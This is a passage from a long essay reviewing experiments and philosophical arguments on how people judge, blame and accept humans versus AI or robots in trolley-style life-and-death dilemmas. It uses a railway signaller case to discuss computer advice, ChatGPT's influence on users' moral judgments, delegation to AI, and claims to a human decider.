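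For the chute version, these averages also leave out participants who rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment. Komatsu and colleagues excluded about 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans who had read about the robot for this reason. This makes sense for comparing blame, since someone who sets the slider to zero because they think robots can't be guilty isn't praising the robot's choice. But after a real accident, these people would look for someone else to blame, and many would presumably choose the designer or the railway company.

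### When people expect different things from humans and machines

The norms people apply to humans and machines differ more when the sacrifice is more disturbing. Chu and Liu (2023), in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, compared the ordinary trolley case with one that involves pushing a man off a footbridge. In the trolley case, participants applied similar, utilitarian norms to humans and robots. In the footbridge case, more participants thought a robot should act than thought a human should.

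Chu and Liu also found that the more strongly participants thought an agent should make a choice, the more moral they afterwards judged that choice to be, whether the agent was a human or a robot. This result may conflict less than it seems to with the finding that people apply the same norm to both but blame the robot more for inaction, because how moral a decision was and how much blame the agent deserves are different questions.

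Yuyan Zhang and three colleagues also used the trolley and footbridge cases. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes what seems to be their third experiment. Participants rated the AI's and the human's choices as equally moral and equally wrong. Yet in the trolley case they thought it less permissible for the AI to act than for the human, and blamed the AI more when it did. In the footbridge case they treated the two alike. Both results are roughly the opposite of what Chu and Liu found for norms. The conflict may arise because the agent was an AI in one study and a robot in the other, but ordinary differences in samples and wording may also contribute.

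People don't always expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans. Chen and Xie describe 2025 work by Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff on dividing scarce resources, in which people were more likely to think that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than that a human should. Kneer and Viehoff also argued that differences in how people judge humans and machines are unlikely to show up in dilemmas where most people already favour saving the larger number. The points case is one of these. If about 70% of people want the train diverted whoever is at the switch, the figure for the machine has less room to be higher than it would if opinion were evenly divided.

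The eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, made the agent choose whom to rescue from an accident, with no option of doing nothing. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, people judged it more favourably for rescuing the two. So a preference for robots that save the larger number may depend on believing that nobody on either side is to blame. The points case stipulates this, but people who read about a real accident may not believe it.

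### The train that should have stopped

Danielson's survey about an autonomous train shows how much can depend on such beliefs. Only 37% of the votes favored having the train take the side track. Danielson contrasts this with a 2007 study by John Mikhail, in which 90% said that a human bystander could divert the trolley. Taken at face value, these results mean that diverting the trolley would lose its majority support if a machine replaced the human.

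Most of that gap probably has other causes. The Neutral option got slightly more votes than Yes, and about 59% of the non-neutral votes were for diverting the train. Many of those who chose Neutral or No were rejecting the set-up. In one university class of 22, 84% of the vote went to an answer saying that the robot should stop the train.

People seem to expect an automated railway to prevent the dilemma from arising. A passenger may forgive a signaller for having only two bad options, but ask why a company that could afford an intelligent computer didn't buy better brakes. Still, people also refused to accept the dilemma when a human made the decision. Almost half of the 73 people in the companion survey were counting on a shouted warning to save the one person on the side track.

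People seemed to blame the victims only when a machine made the decision. Three answers that held people on the tracks responsible for being there drew between 38% and 46% of the votes in their groups, and no such answer appeared in the survey about the human bystander. Danielson later asked 92 students about an accidental death involving a driverless car, and again found that people shifted blame onto the humans involved. He worries that a principle requiring human responsibility could unintentionally place that responsibility on the people the machine hits.

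However, the survey can't establish that the machine caused this. Participants could see earlier answers and their vote counts before choosing, so 34 votes for an answer aren't 34 independent opinions. One forceful early respondent might influence a whole group. When the bystander was human, perhaps nobody blamed the victims early enough for others to copy that answer.

The survey also did not ask the same question about a human. The people who judged a human bystander came from a different pool, answered at a different time, and read a different text. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to read about a human or an autonomous train, and would hide other people's answers until each person had responded. The mine-train experiments assign people at random, and most of their American participants accept the switch whether a robot or a human makes it.

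### When the story mentions programmers

The usual mine-train story doesn't mention the people who built and installed the machine at the switch. Chen and Xie added them in an August 2025 experiment with 1,002 American adults, who each read one of four versions. In the first two, either the repairman or the robot stood at the switch. In the other two, the text also said that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and participants judged either the robot or the engineers.

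Chen and Xie asked whether it was permissible for the agent to direct the train towards the single miner and whether the agent should do it. They also asked whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to do so and whether the engineers should.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of programmers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
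| Robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the unexplained robot almost the same. Slightly more people thought the robot should switch the train, but the difference wasn't significant. Approval fell when the text mentioned the engineers, whether participants were judging the robot or the engineers themselves. The four versions differed significantly on both questions, but several individual comparisons were borderline.

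| Comparison | Permissible: gap in points (p) | Should: gap in points (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman and robot | 0.1 (0.988) | 5.6 (0.143) |
| Robot and programmed robot | 9.2 (0.029) | 10.4 (0.008) |
| Robot and engineers | 8.1 (0.053) | 13.4 (0.001) |
| Repairman and programmed robot | 9.3 (0.027) | 4.8 (0.233) |
| Repairman and engineers | 8.2 (0.050) | 7.8 (0.058) |

The comparison between the repairman and the engineers is the closest match to that between a signaller who decides on the spot and a designer who decides in advance. The engineers got less approval than the repairman on both questions, but neither difference is clearly significant at the usual 0.05 level. With ten comparisons, some may also fall below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below 0.005, and only the gap between the robot and the engineers on the "should" question meets that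 threshold.

The general effect is better supported than this suggests. Taken together, the two versions that mention engineers differ from the two that don't by about nine points on each question, with roughly 500 people in each group. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning the engineers probably makes people somewhat less willing to approve of the sacrifice, though most still approve.

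Patrick Lin suggested that a programmer who plans such a death in advance could look like a premeditated killer. Few participants seem to have judged the programmer that severely, since 62.9% thought it permissible to program the robot to do it. But Chen and Xie didn't measure blame, so people might approve of the engineers' rule and still blame them more than they would blame a repairman after somebody died. They might also blame the engineers heavily for a robot that did nothing and let four people die.

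Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop in approval. The first is that programming the robot makes killing one to save four a general rule, and a person who accepts one desperate act in a mine may not want a company to adopt such a rule. The second is that people object to giving a machine such a decision at all, and mentioning the programmers reminds them that somebody chose to do so.

Participants' written reasons provide some evidence, although Chen and Xie used a language model to sort them and consider the results tentative. The objection that robots shouldn't make life-and-death decisions was the main theme for 7.6% of people judging the unexplained robot and 12.4% of those judging the programmed one, which fits the second explanation. But it was the main theme for only 5.6% of those judging the engineers, and approval of the engineers was about as low. Something else must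 have lowered it, and worry about a standing policy is a reasonable candidate. The written reasons can't confirm this because none of the eight themes isolates that worry.

Another 12.0% of those judging the engineers distinguished killing somebody from letting people die, compared with 7.2% for either robot. The figure for the repairman was even higher, at 14.2%, yet 71.1% thought he could switch the train. People seem to think about the distinction more when judging a human, but that doesn't explain why the engineers got less approval than the repairman.

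The word "programmed" may also make the robot seem less like an agent. According to Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, people judge machines more like humans when they credit them with more capacity to plan and act, so they might not judge a robot that only carries out instructions the way they judge the repairman. This could explain the lower figures for the programmed robot, but not the figures for the engineers, who are people and can plan.

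Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that switching the train was impermissible but should happen. Taken literally, this means that somebody should do wrong. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma the duty to save lives can override the prohibition on killing without removing it. A simpler possibility is that some participants took "permissible" to mean "allowed by the rules", as a driver might say that speeding to a hospital isn't allowed but is the right thing to do. If so, part of the drop in approval for engineers might reflect doubts about whether a company would be allowed to write such a program. Those doubts can't explain the whole drop, because approval also fell on the "should" question.

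Researchers could test the policy explanation directly by telling some participants that the engineers' program covers only this switch on this day, and telling others that it covers every mine the company owns. If people dislike the standing rule, approval should be lower in the second group. Chen and Xie also didn't say whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples, and they suggest that people might judge an explicit rule more strictly because it seems more deliberate. If they are right, a company could look better by installing a trained controller, even though it would understand that controller's choices less well.

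## What computer advice does to choices and to blame in experiments

In the mine-train experiments, either a human or a robot makes the decision without advice. A signaller whose screen shows "divert" does have advice, which could change what she thinks is right and how much other people blame her if they think she chose wrongly.

### Early ChatGPT as a moral adviser

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested an early version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT two weeks after its release in late 2022. They asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers contained arguments for the sacrifice and others contained arguments against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

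A week later, 1,851 people in the United States took part in an online experiment. Each person read one of the answers with either the ordinary trolley case, which involves a switch, or the footbridge case, and then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read that it came from a moral adviser, with every reference to ChatGPT removed.

People approved of the sacrifice more often if they had read advice in favour of it than if they had read advice against it. This was true in both the switch and footbridge cases, whether or not ChatGPT was named as the source (p < 0.001 each time). In the switch case, which is closer to the signaller's situation, naming ChatGPT made no detectable difference to the advice's effect (p = 0.62). In the footbridge case, the advice changed the majority view.

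In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) describe a follow-up from May 2023 that reused the footbridge case and two of the earlier answers. They removed the argument from some copies of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows how many people in the two experiments thought it right to push the man.

| Experiment and stated source | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in points |
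|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2023, moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| 2023, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| 2023, moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| 2023, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice because it relieves them of a hard choice, and that they find reasons for following it afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the source a lesser moral authority but rated the same advice as more plausible, perhaps because they wanted a better reason for having listened to a chatbot.

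A signaller may therefore follow the word "divert" alone as readily as advice that comes with reasons, so the railway can't count on reasons to make her more critical of what the computer tells her.

Krügel and colleagues concluded that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot, but that is too strong for the footbridge case. In 2022, the gap there was 17 points smaller when the advice carried ChatGPT's name. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but the experiment doesn't show that the two effects were equal. The gap was also smaller for ChatGPT in 2023, especially when the advice included an argument. People may discount moral advice a little when they know it comes from a chatbot, but it clearly still influences them.

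The size of these effects is also uncertain. The 2022 analysis included only the 767 people (41%) who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Someone who rejected the advice might later misremember it as agreeing with her own view, and leaving out such people would make the advice look more persuasive than it was. Both experiments also lacked a group that received no advice, so they show how far apart opposite recommendations left people, but not how far either recommendation moved them from what they would have thought alone.

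Participants didn't seem to notice the influence. In 2022, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But when they said what they would have thought without it, their answers still leaned towards the advice they had read (p < 0.01 in all four comparisons). The advice was assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand, and their answers should have matched if they could set the advice aside. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that others would have made the same judgment without advice.

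So if an inquiry asks a signaller whether the screen influenced her, an honest "no" is weak evidence that it didn't.

### What language models advise

The chatbot in these experiments is long out of date. In their follow-up paper, Krügel and colleagues noted that ChatGPT had learned to recognise the trolley problem and no longer took a side. But such a model may still pick one if the user insists.

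Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave twelve moral scenarios to ChatGPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, they asked it again to pick one of the options. Asked to choose between pushing a man off a bridge, flipping a switch and doing nothing, both models chose the switch. In a separate footbridge question, both chose not to push. Iranian students who had answered the three-way question in an earlier study were far more divided, with 34% choosing the switch, 27% pushing the man and 39% doing nothing.

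The models sometimes gave different answers. In one scenario, a driver can save a mother and her two children by swerving off the road, but swerving will kill an elderly woman. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT gave swerving a 3 and Claude gave it a 6. Two railways that bought their computer advisers from different suppliers could therefore give their signallers opposite recommendations.

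Barabadi and colleagues report only one answer per question from each model, so their results can't show how often a model would give the same answer again. When they compared the models with later versions, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 made the same choice 82.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 70.6% of the time. All four models are now old, but a routine update could still change the moral advice on railway signallers' screens without anyone having decided to change it.

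*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. One possible reason is that a more logical model can count lives more easily than it can respect rights, which are harder to express in terms it can apply. The article also describes a possible loop in which a model learns a moral leaning from what people write online and passes it back to users as advice, which may strengthen the leaning.

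These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a model may decline to answer an open question but pick from a list. In the signal box, a model that declines to advise would be useless with twenty seconds left, so the engineers would have to instruct it to choose. Its answers to famous philosophical examples are then a poor guide to what it will recommend. The engineers would need to test it many times with their own instructions and scenes, and again after every update.

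### Trusting an adviser and following it

People can be influenced by an adviser they say they distrust. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read two life-and-death dilemmas and judged each before seeing any advice. One dilemma resembled the points case, such as whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. In the other, killing somebody was the means of saving the rest, for example smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find a group in hiding.

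An adviser then recommended either killing the one for the greater good or refusing because killing is wrong. Each participant saw only human advisers or only AI advisers. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice, and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. They also seemed to treat good advice from an AI as a fluke. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser again, but this wasn't true of AI advisers.

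In the dilemmas that resemble the points case, 70.3% of participants favoured sacrificing the one, and they tended to trust utilitarian advisers more than advisers who refused to kill. Much of this trust came from agreement with the advice. When Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, participants trusted the advisers who refused to kill somewhat more than the utilitarian ones, even in these dilemmas. A signaller who already favours diverting will probably trust a computer that recommends it, but the recommendation itself may slightly reduce that trust.

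This distrust doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, in which people readily followed ChatGPT, because those experiments measured whether the advice affected people's judgments, not what they thought of the adviser. Another experiment found a similar split when human and AI experts either advised on ethical decisions or made them. Participants considered the human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often.

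Training in ethics may not protect people from the influence of computer advice either. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study, found that an AI adviser's written recommendations could sway the moral judgments of military cadets whose education included ethical decision-making. The study used only one kind of trade-off and didn't follow the cadets over many decisions to see whether they gradually adopted the outlook reflected in its advice. Such long-term effects matter on a railway because a signaller might see the computer's routine recommendations for years before any runaway, and could by then have developed automation bias.

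### Whether advice reduces the blame

Myers and Everett also asked participants how much they would blame someone who followed the adviser's advice. Participants would blame that person slightly more if the adviser was an AI rather than a human expert (standardised coefficient 0.22, p < 0.001). Because they never judged a person who had decided without advice, it is unclear whether following an AI adds to a person's blame or following a human expert reduces it.

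*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) did include people who decided without advice, though nobody's life was at stake. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a project that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice from a human or from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to take either the selfish or the generous option.

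A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each kind of choice and advice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three points from the person who had made the choice. They spent 5.41 points on average when that person had been selfish without any advice. The table shows what they spent when the selfish person had read advice.

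| Advice before the selfish choice | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Take the selfish option | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Take the generous option | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice raised it by about an eighth. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

The participants also divided responsibility between the person who chose and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all on the person) to 100 (all on the adviser). When the person had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. When the advice was generous, the averages were 37.5 and 35.0. People assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser, but the difference was only two or three points, and it didn't show up in the punishments. Leib and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

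If people judged a signaller in the same way, bad advice from a computer would slightly reduce the blame on her, nearly as much as bad advice from a colleague would. She would be blamed more if she ignored good advice. She might even be punished slightly more for rightly overriding the computer than if she had received no advice. People who chose generously after reading selfish advice received slightly more punishment than those who chose generously with no advice (about 2.2 points compared with 1.9). But people may be much less forgiving of someone who follows bad advice when the result is a death.

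*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) examines computers both as advisers and as decision-makers. It uses real cases from Florida in which a court had to decide whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. In one study, 200 people read about a judge who followed advice from an AI program or from another judge. In another, 194 people read about bail decisions made by either an AI program or a judge. Both groups rated several kinds of responsibility on a seven-point scale.

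Participants blamed humans and AI programs about equally, whether they gave advice or made the decision. They thought the humans had more authority, more of the necessary skills and a greater duty to protect defendants' rights or prevent further crimes. Ratings were highest for answerability, the expectation that humans and AI programs should justify what they had recommended or decided. Participants expected this slightly more of human advisers than of AI advisers, by 0.17 points, but equally of humans and AI programs that made the decision themselves.

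The bail experiments don't show whether advice protects the person who follows it from blame, because participants who read about advice rated the adviser but not the judge. The cases also weren't about life and death, though a mistake could keep someone in jail or leave him free to commit another crime.

### The people behind the computer

Leib and colleagues gave participants only two parties to hold responsible. When people can also blame the computer's makers, the computer's share may be much smaller. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked 180 people to divide 100% of the responsibility among four parties in each of a set of scenarios based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, they gave 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI. Nobody in the scenarios acted on a computer's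 advice as the signaller does, so the results can't show how much responsibility people would give her.

Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one. This is only a correlation, but Joo then ran experiments that gave some participants a more human description of the AI. In one, Joo described the AI as a tall 30-year-old called Tay who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. Joo concludes that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame people give it. A railway that gave its signalling computer a name and a personality might therefore receive less of the blame.

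Averages can also hide disagreement about whether it makes sense to blame machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which covers three studies with 1,153 people, found that participants who thought machines unsuitable targets of blame didn't blame them, while those who disagreed blamed machines as much as anyone else. Participants also put a lot of blame on the system's developers and users. An explanation from the AI generally didn't change how much they blamed any of the three. But when the explanation revealed open discrimination, for example by race or gender, blame increased for the developers and users and stayed the same for the AI.

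### An experiment with all three arrangements

None of these experiments compares an unaided human, an advised human and an automatic decision in the points case. Leib and colleagues included people who decided alone and people who received advice, but no computer that made the decision itself. The bail experiments included computers that decided, but did not collect judgments of the human who followed a computer's advice. Combining the results wouldn't provide the missing comparison, because the stakes and the questions were too different.

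An experiment could make the comparison directly by assigning each participant at random to one of twelve versions of the case.

| Arrangement | Advice | What happens to the points | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller decides unaided | None | Diverted or left | 2 |
| Signaller has a computer's advice | Divert or leave | Diverted or left | 4 |
| Signaller has a colleague's advice | Divert or leave | Diverted or left | 4 |
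| Computer decides | None | Diverted or left | 2 |

Every version would spell out the stipulations of the points case. Since people approve less of the sacrifice when the story mentions engineers, every version with a computer should mention the people who designed it. Some versions would have a colleague give the advice, because a signaller might get less blame for following advice from any source, not just a computer.

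Participants would rate how much they blame the signaller, the computer, the designer and the railway company on separate scales. This would show whether a computer's advice moves blame from the signaller to the designer or simply reduces it. If participants had to divide a fixed total, less blame for the signaller would automatically mean more for somebody else. If they blamed the advised signaller as much as the unaided one for a wrong choice, and hardly anyone blamed the designer of a computer that had recommended it, that would be evidence of a moral crumple zone. Participants should also say whether diverting was permissible and who owes the families an explanation, because people sometimes say they blame someone when they mean only that he caused a death.

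The experiment would need about 4,700 people because the differences between human and AI advisers have been small so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions, it would need about 390 people in each of its twelve versions.

A companion experiment could measure choices by putting participants in the signaller's place. They would have twenty seconds to divert the train or leave the points, while the screen showed the computer's advice to "divert", its advice to "leave", or no advice. Comparing each advised group with the group given no advice would show how far each recommendation changes people's choices. The analysis should include everyone, even those who later misremember the advice. Some participants could spend an hour routing ordinary trains on the computer's recommendations before the runaway appears, since a real signaller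 would probably have relied on the computer for years.

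## Whether people accept a computer making the decision, and whether that settles anything

Suppose a passer-by walks into the empty signal box, sees the runaway train and pulls the lever. Someone who reads about it later could think he did the right thing and still not want the railway to leave the box unlocked for whoever happens to be nearby. In the same way, people can approve of what a computer did without wanting it to make the decision.

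The mine-train experiments mostly measured whether people approved of the choice. Most of Chen and Xie's participants thought a robot could permissibly switch the train, but they may not have wanted a robot to make that decision.

People find a machine's choice far more acceptable when they would have made it themselves. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine* reports this result from a small study in which 34 participants made their own choices in driverless-car dilemmas and rated the AI's.

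Studies disagree about whether people care more about the choice or about who makes it. In the trolley experiment that opens *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants seemed to care more about whether a human or an AI had decided than about what it had decided. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that participants preferred that a human driver decide, but cared more about the moral belief behind the choice than about who made it.

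### Nine studies of who should decide

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked directly who should decide. Participants recruited online in the United States and Canada rated whether it was appropriate for a human or a machine to make a certain kind of decision, whether that decider should make it, and whether that decider should be forbidden from making it. Bigman and Gray averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more acceptance. Each participant in these experiments rated only one decider.

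| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants preferred the doctor even when the surgery succeeded, which suggests that they don't object to machines simply because they expect them to decide badly. In a further experiment, some participants read that the drone strike had killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few civilians. They accepted both the colonel and the computer more than participants who read about the dead children did, but the gap between colonel and computer didn't change significantly.

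Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to how people see a machine's mind. Participants rated the parole computer fairly low for agency, the capacity to think and plan (2.73 out of 5, against 3.88 for the human committee), and very low for experience, the capacity to feel (1.20 against 3.70). When Bigman and Gray controlled for these ratings, the difference in acceptance shrank, and in several experiments it was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove that perceived mind causes the aversion, since people who dislike the idea of a computer deciding may rate its mind lower for that reason.

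In a more direct test, some participants heard a medical computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, and others heard a flat voice say it had none. The expressive voice raised the rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance was almost the same (2.43 and 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may unnerve people, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Most participants also probably didn't believe the computer had emotions, since the higher rating was still only 1.95.

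In another experiment, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, with options close to the three arrangements in the signal box. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor advised by the computer. Bigman and Gray treat this result as fairly inconclusive, but it suggests that many people who reject an automatic decision would welcome a computer's advice.

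Accuracy mattered a great deal when people could compare the doctor with the computer. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose the computer. In another group, where the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so about two thirds of people would apparently prefer the doctor at equal success rates but choose the computer to avoid 20 failures in 100. The 93% who chose the doctor at equal rates therefore did not necessarily have a strong preference.

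When participants rated only one decider, its success rate made no significant difference, even though they had all read that doctors average 75%. The computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and the average doctor 2.94, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). A railway that announces a very accurate computer may therefore persuade fewer people than one that publishes its signallers' record beside the computer's.

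Bigman and Gray didn't test whether people object just as much to machines making non-moral decisions. Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) varied the stakes in two online studies, asking people to judge what human and artificial agents did in dilemmas where lives were at risk and in others where the consequences were serious but not lethal. The milder cases were still moral dilemmas, though, so comparing them with the life-and-death ones can't show how people feel about machines making non-moral decisions.

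### When the decision is one's own

People may find it more attractive to have a machine make a hard choice when they would otherwise have to make it themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants, who chose between real charities. A donation would buy a mosquito net for one child unless the participant redirected it to vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both donations reduce young children's risk of dying, and the experimenters paid out one donation in ten.

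Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a human. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. The preference for the AI in the second experiment was stronger when the donation was real. In that case, 29.7% delegated to the AI and 15.9% to a human, compared with 25.9% and 20.7% when the donation was hypothetical.

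Hüholt and Szech think that people partly persuade themselves to trust the machine because they want to be rid of the responsibility. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Those who could delegate only to a human rated the AI 2.47 in both cases. The difference is small, but since the AI hadn't changed, it probably came from the participants' situation.

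These results don't overturn Bigman and Gray's. Most participants made the choice themselves, and the human alternative was a random stranger, not a doctor or a trained signaller. Giving a net to one child instead of vitamins to seven is also very different from killing a man on a side track. But the results suggest that a signaller might want to leave the decision to a computer when the workers on the track would rather she made it herself.

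### Reluctance as evidence of a moral truth

If most people don't want a machine to decide who dies, perhaps they have noticed something that philosophers should take seriously. The argument could go like this:

1. Most people think a machine shouldn't make life-and-death decisions, even when it decides well.
2. A widely shared moral reaction is evidence that something is wrong, unless there is a better explanation for it.
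3. There is no better explanation for this one.
4. So there is evidence that a machine shouldn't decide.

Arguing from people's shared reactions is defensible. Thomson relied on nearly everyone's conviction that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, and many philosophers treat such convictions as data. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes John Harris's reply to people who would program cars according to popular opinion, which is that a preference for killing one person rather than another doesn't become moral because millions share it. Harris is right, but people who argue from shared reactions claim only that they are fallible evidence.

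Bigman and Gray's explanation raises a bigger problem for treating this reluctance as evidence. If people are reluctant because they believe that machines can't think or feel, their reluctance isn't independent support for the right-reasons argument, which starts from much the same belief. That argument already covers the possibility that machines lack the relevant attitudes and that this matters. If it doesn't matter, the millions of people who think it does are all making the same mistake.

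People's reactions also depend on things that seem to have little to do with whether a machine should be allowed to decide. Müller and Keiser had 578 people rate the use of humans, computer programs and AI for tasks such as diagnosing cancer. Participants found AI less morally acceptable than humans, but more acceptable in a high-status organisation than in a low-status one. Perhaps they assumed that a famous hospital checks its software. If so, they were worried about mistakes, but in the points case the human and the computer are equally accurate.

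For the railway, the argument supports an advised signaller over automatic points only if she is about as accurate as the computer. Evidence that most people would choose a much better machine over the doctor suggests that whatever they have noticed is not very important. It also doesn't help decide which track the train should take, since someone who wants a person in the signal box may want that person to divert the train every time.

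### Reluctance as a bias that costs lives

A railway engineer might draw the opposite conclusion from the same surveys:

1. When two arrangements differ in how many people they kill, the railway should choose the one that kills fewer.
2. People sometimes prefer a human decider even when a machine would save more lives.
3. Acting on that preference would therefore kill people unnecessarily.
4. So the railway should treat the preference as a bias and not let it decide the matter.

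If a signaller picked the right track 75 times in 100 and the computer 95 times, as in the hospital example, then in 100 runaways with five people on one track and one on the other, 200 people would die under the signaller and 120 under the computer. Letting the signaller override the computer could lose much of that advantage, because an override helps only if it is more likely to correct an error than to create one.

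However, calling the preference a bias assumes that deaths are all that should count in choosing a decider, which the reluctant person denies. Someone who overestimates the signaller's accuracy has made a mistake, but a person who knows how accurate both she and the computer are and still wants her to decide may value something else. In Bigman and Gray's side-by-side comparison, most people chose the better machine once they saw the figures together, so any preference they had for a human can reasonably be put down to a mistake or an oversight. But 28% still chose the doctor, and the experiment doesn't show whether they disbelieved the figures or objected on principle.

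Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan to ask about 1,500 American adults how much better an AI would have to perform before they accepted it as, for example, a judge or an autonomous weapon, with or without human oversight. Someone who names a modest improvement values having a human decide, but weighs that against other goods. Someone who refuses however well the AI performs is harder to describe as merely biased, though their answers may not show whether they are refusing out of principle or stubbornness.

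*Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (Berber, 2023) describes a risk that might worry a principled objector. Automating high-stakes decisions could reduce the evil in the world, but it could also turn people from moral agents into mere moral patients, to whom things are done. That could be a serious loss if machines took over courts, hospitals and parliaments. Automating one set of points seems unlikely to contribute much to it, since most signallers will never face a runaway train.

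In the points case, the computer and the signaller are equally accurate, so choosing her loses no lives at the junction, but the company has to pay her wages. The engineer could object that the money would save more people if the company spent it on better brakes, and that would be a good objection if the company really meant to buy them. The railway must also count the effects of people's reluctance to accept the computer, whether or not that reluctance is reasonable. If automatic points frightened passengers into driving, some of them would die on the roads.

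### A claim to an acceptable decider

People can object to a decider without claiming that it will choose wrongly. Two neighbours in a boundary dispute may refuse an arbitrator neither of them can question, however good her record. The argument for the people on the tracks runs as follows:

1. Anyone with power over other people's lives should exercise it in a way that those people can accept and question.
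2. The workers can question a signaller, and she can acknowledge what her choice means for them.
3. They don't accept a computer as the decider, and it can't answer to them.
4. So they have a claim against the railway to a human decider.

Susienka defends a claim of this kind for at least some high-stakes decisions, even when human experts would agree with the AI. She thinks a person facing a life sentence, or a refusal of life-saving treatment, is owed what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to people just because they are moral agents. In her view, this requires somebody to "bear the moral weight", so it isn't enough for them to read out a computer's conclusion. They must endorse the decision about this particular person and understand what it will do to that person's life.

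Her examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to particular people. She sets aside autonomous weapons and vehicles, partly because their decisions are often too fast for a person to take back control. The signal box case resembles both. The company has duties to the six workers it sent onto the line, but the signaller has only twenty seconds to decide. That gives her little time to appreciate what the side-track worker's life means to him, and gives him no time to question her.

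Susienka also doubts that the power to override a machine would satisfy the claim, because people under pressure to follow the machine will rarely use that power. An advised signaller who always follows the computer's advice doesn't bear the moral weight in Susienka's sense. So the claim supports an advised signaller only if the railway leaves her free to disagree and gives her enough information to decide for herself.

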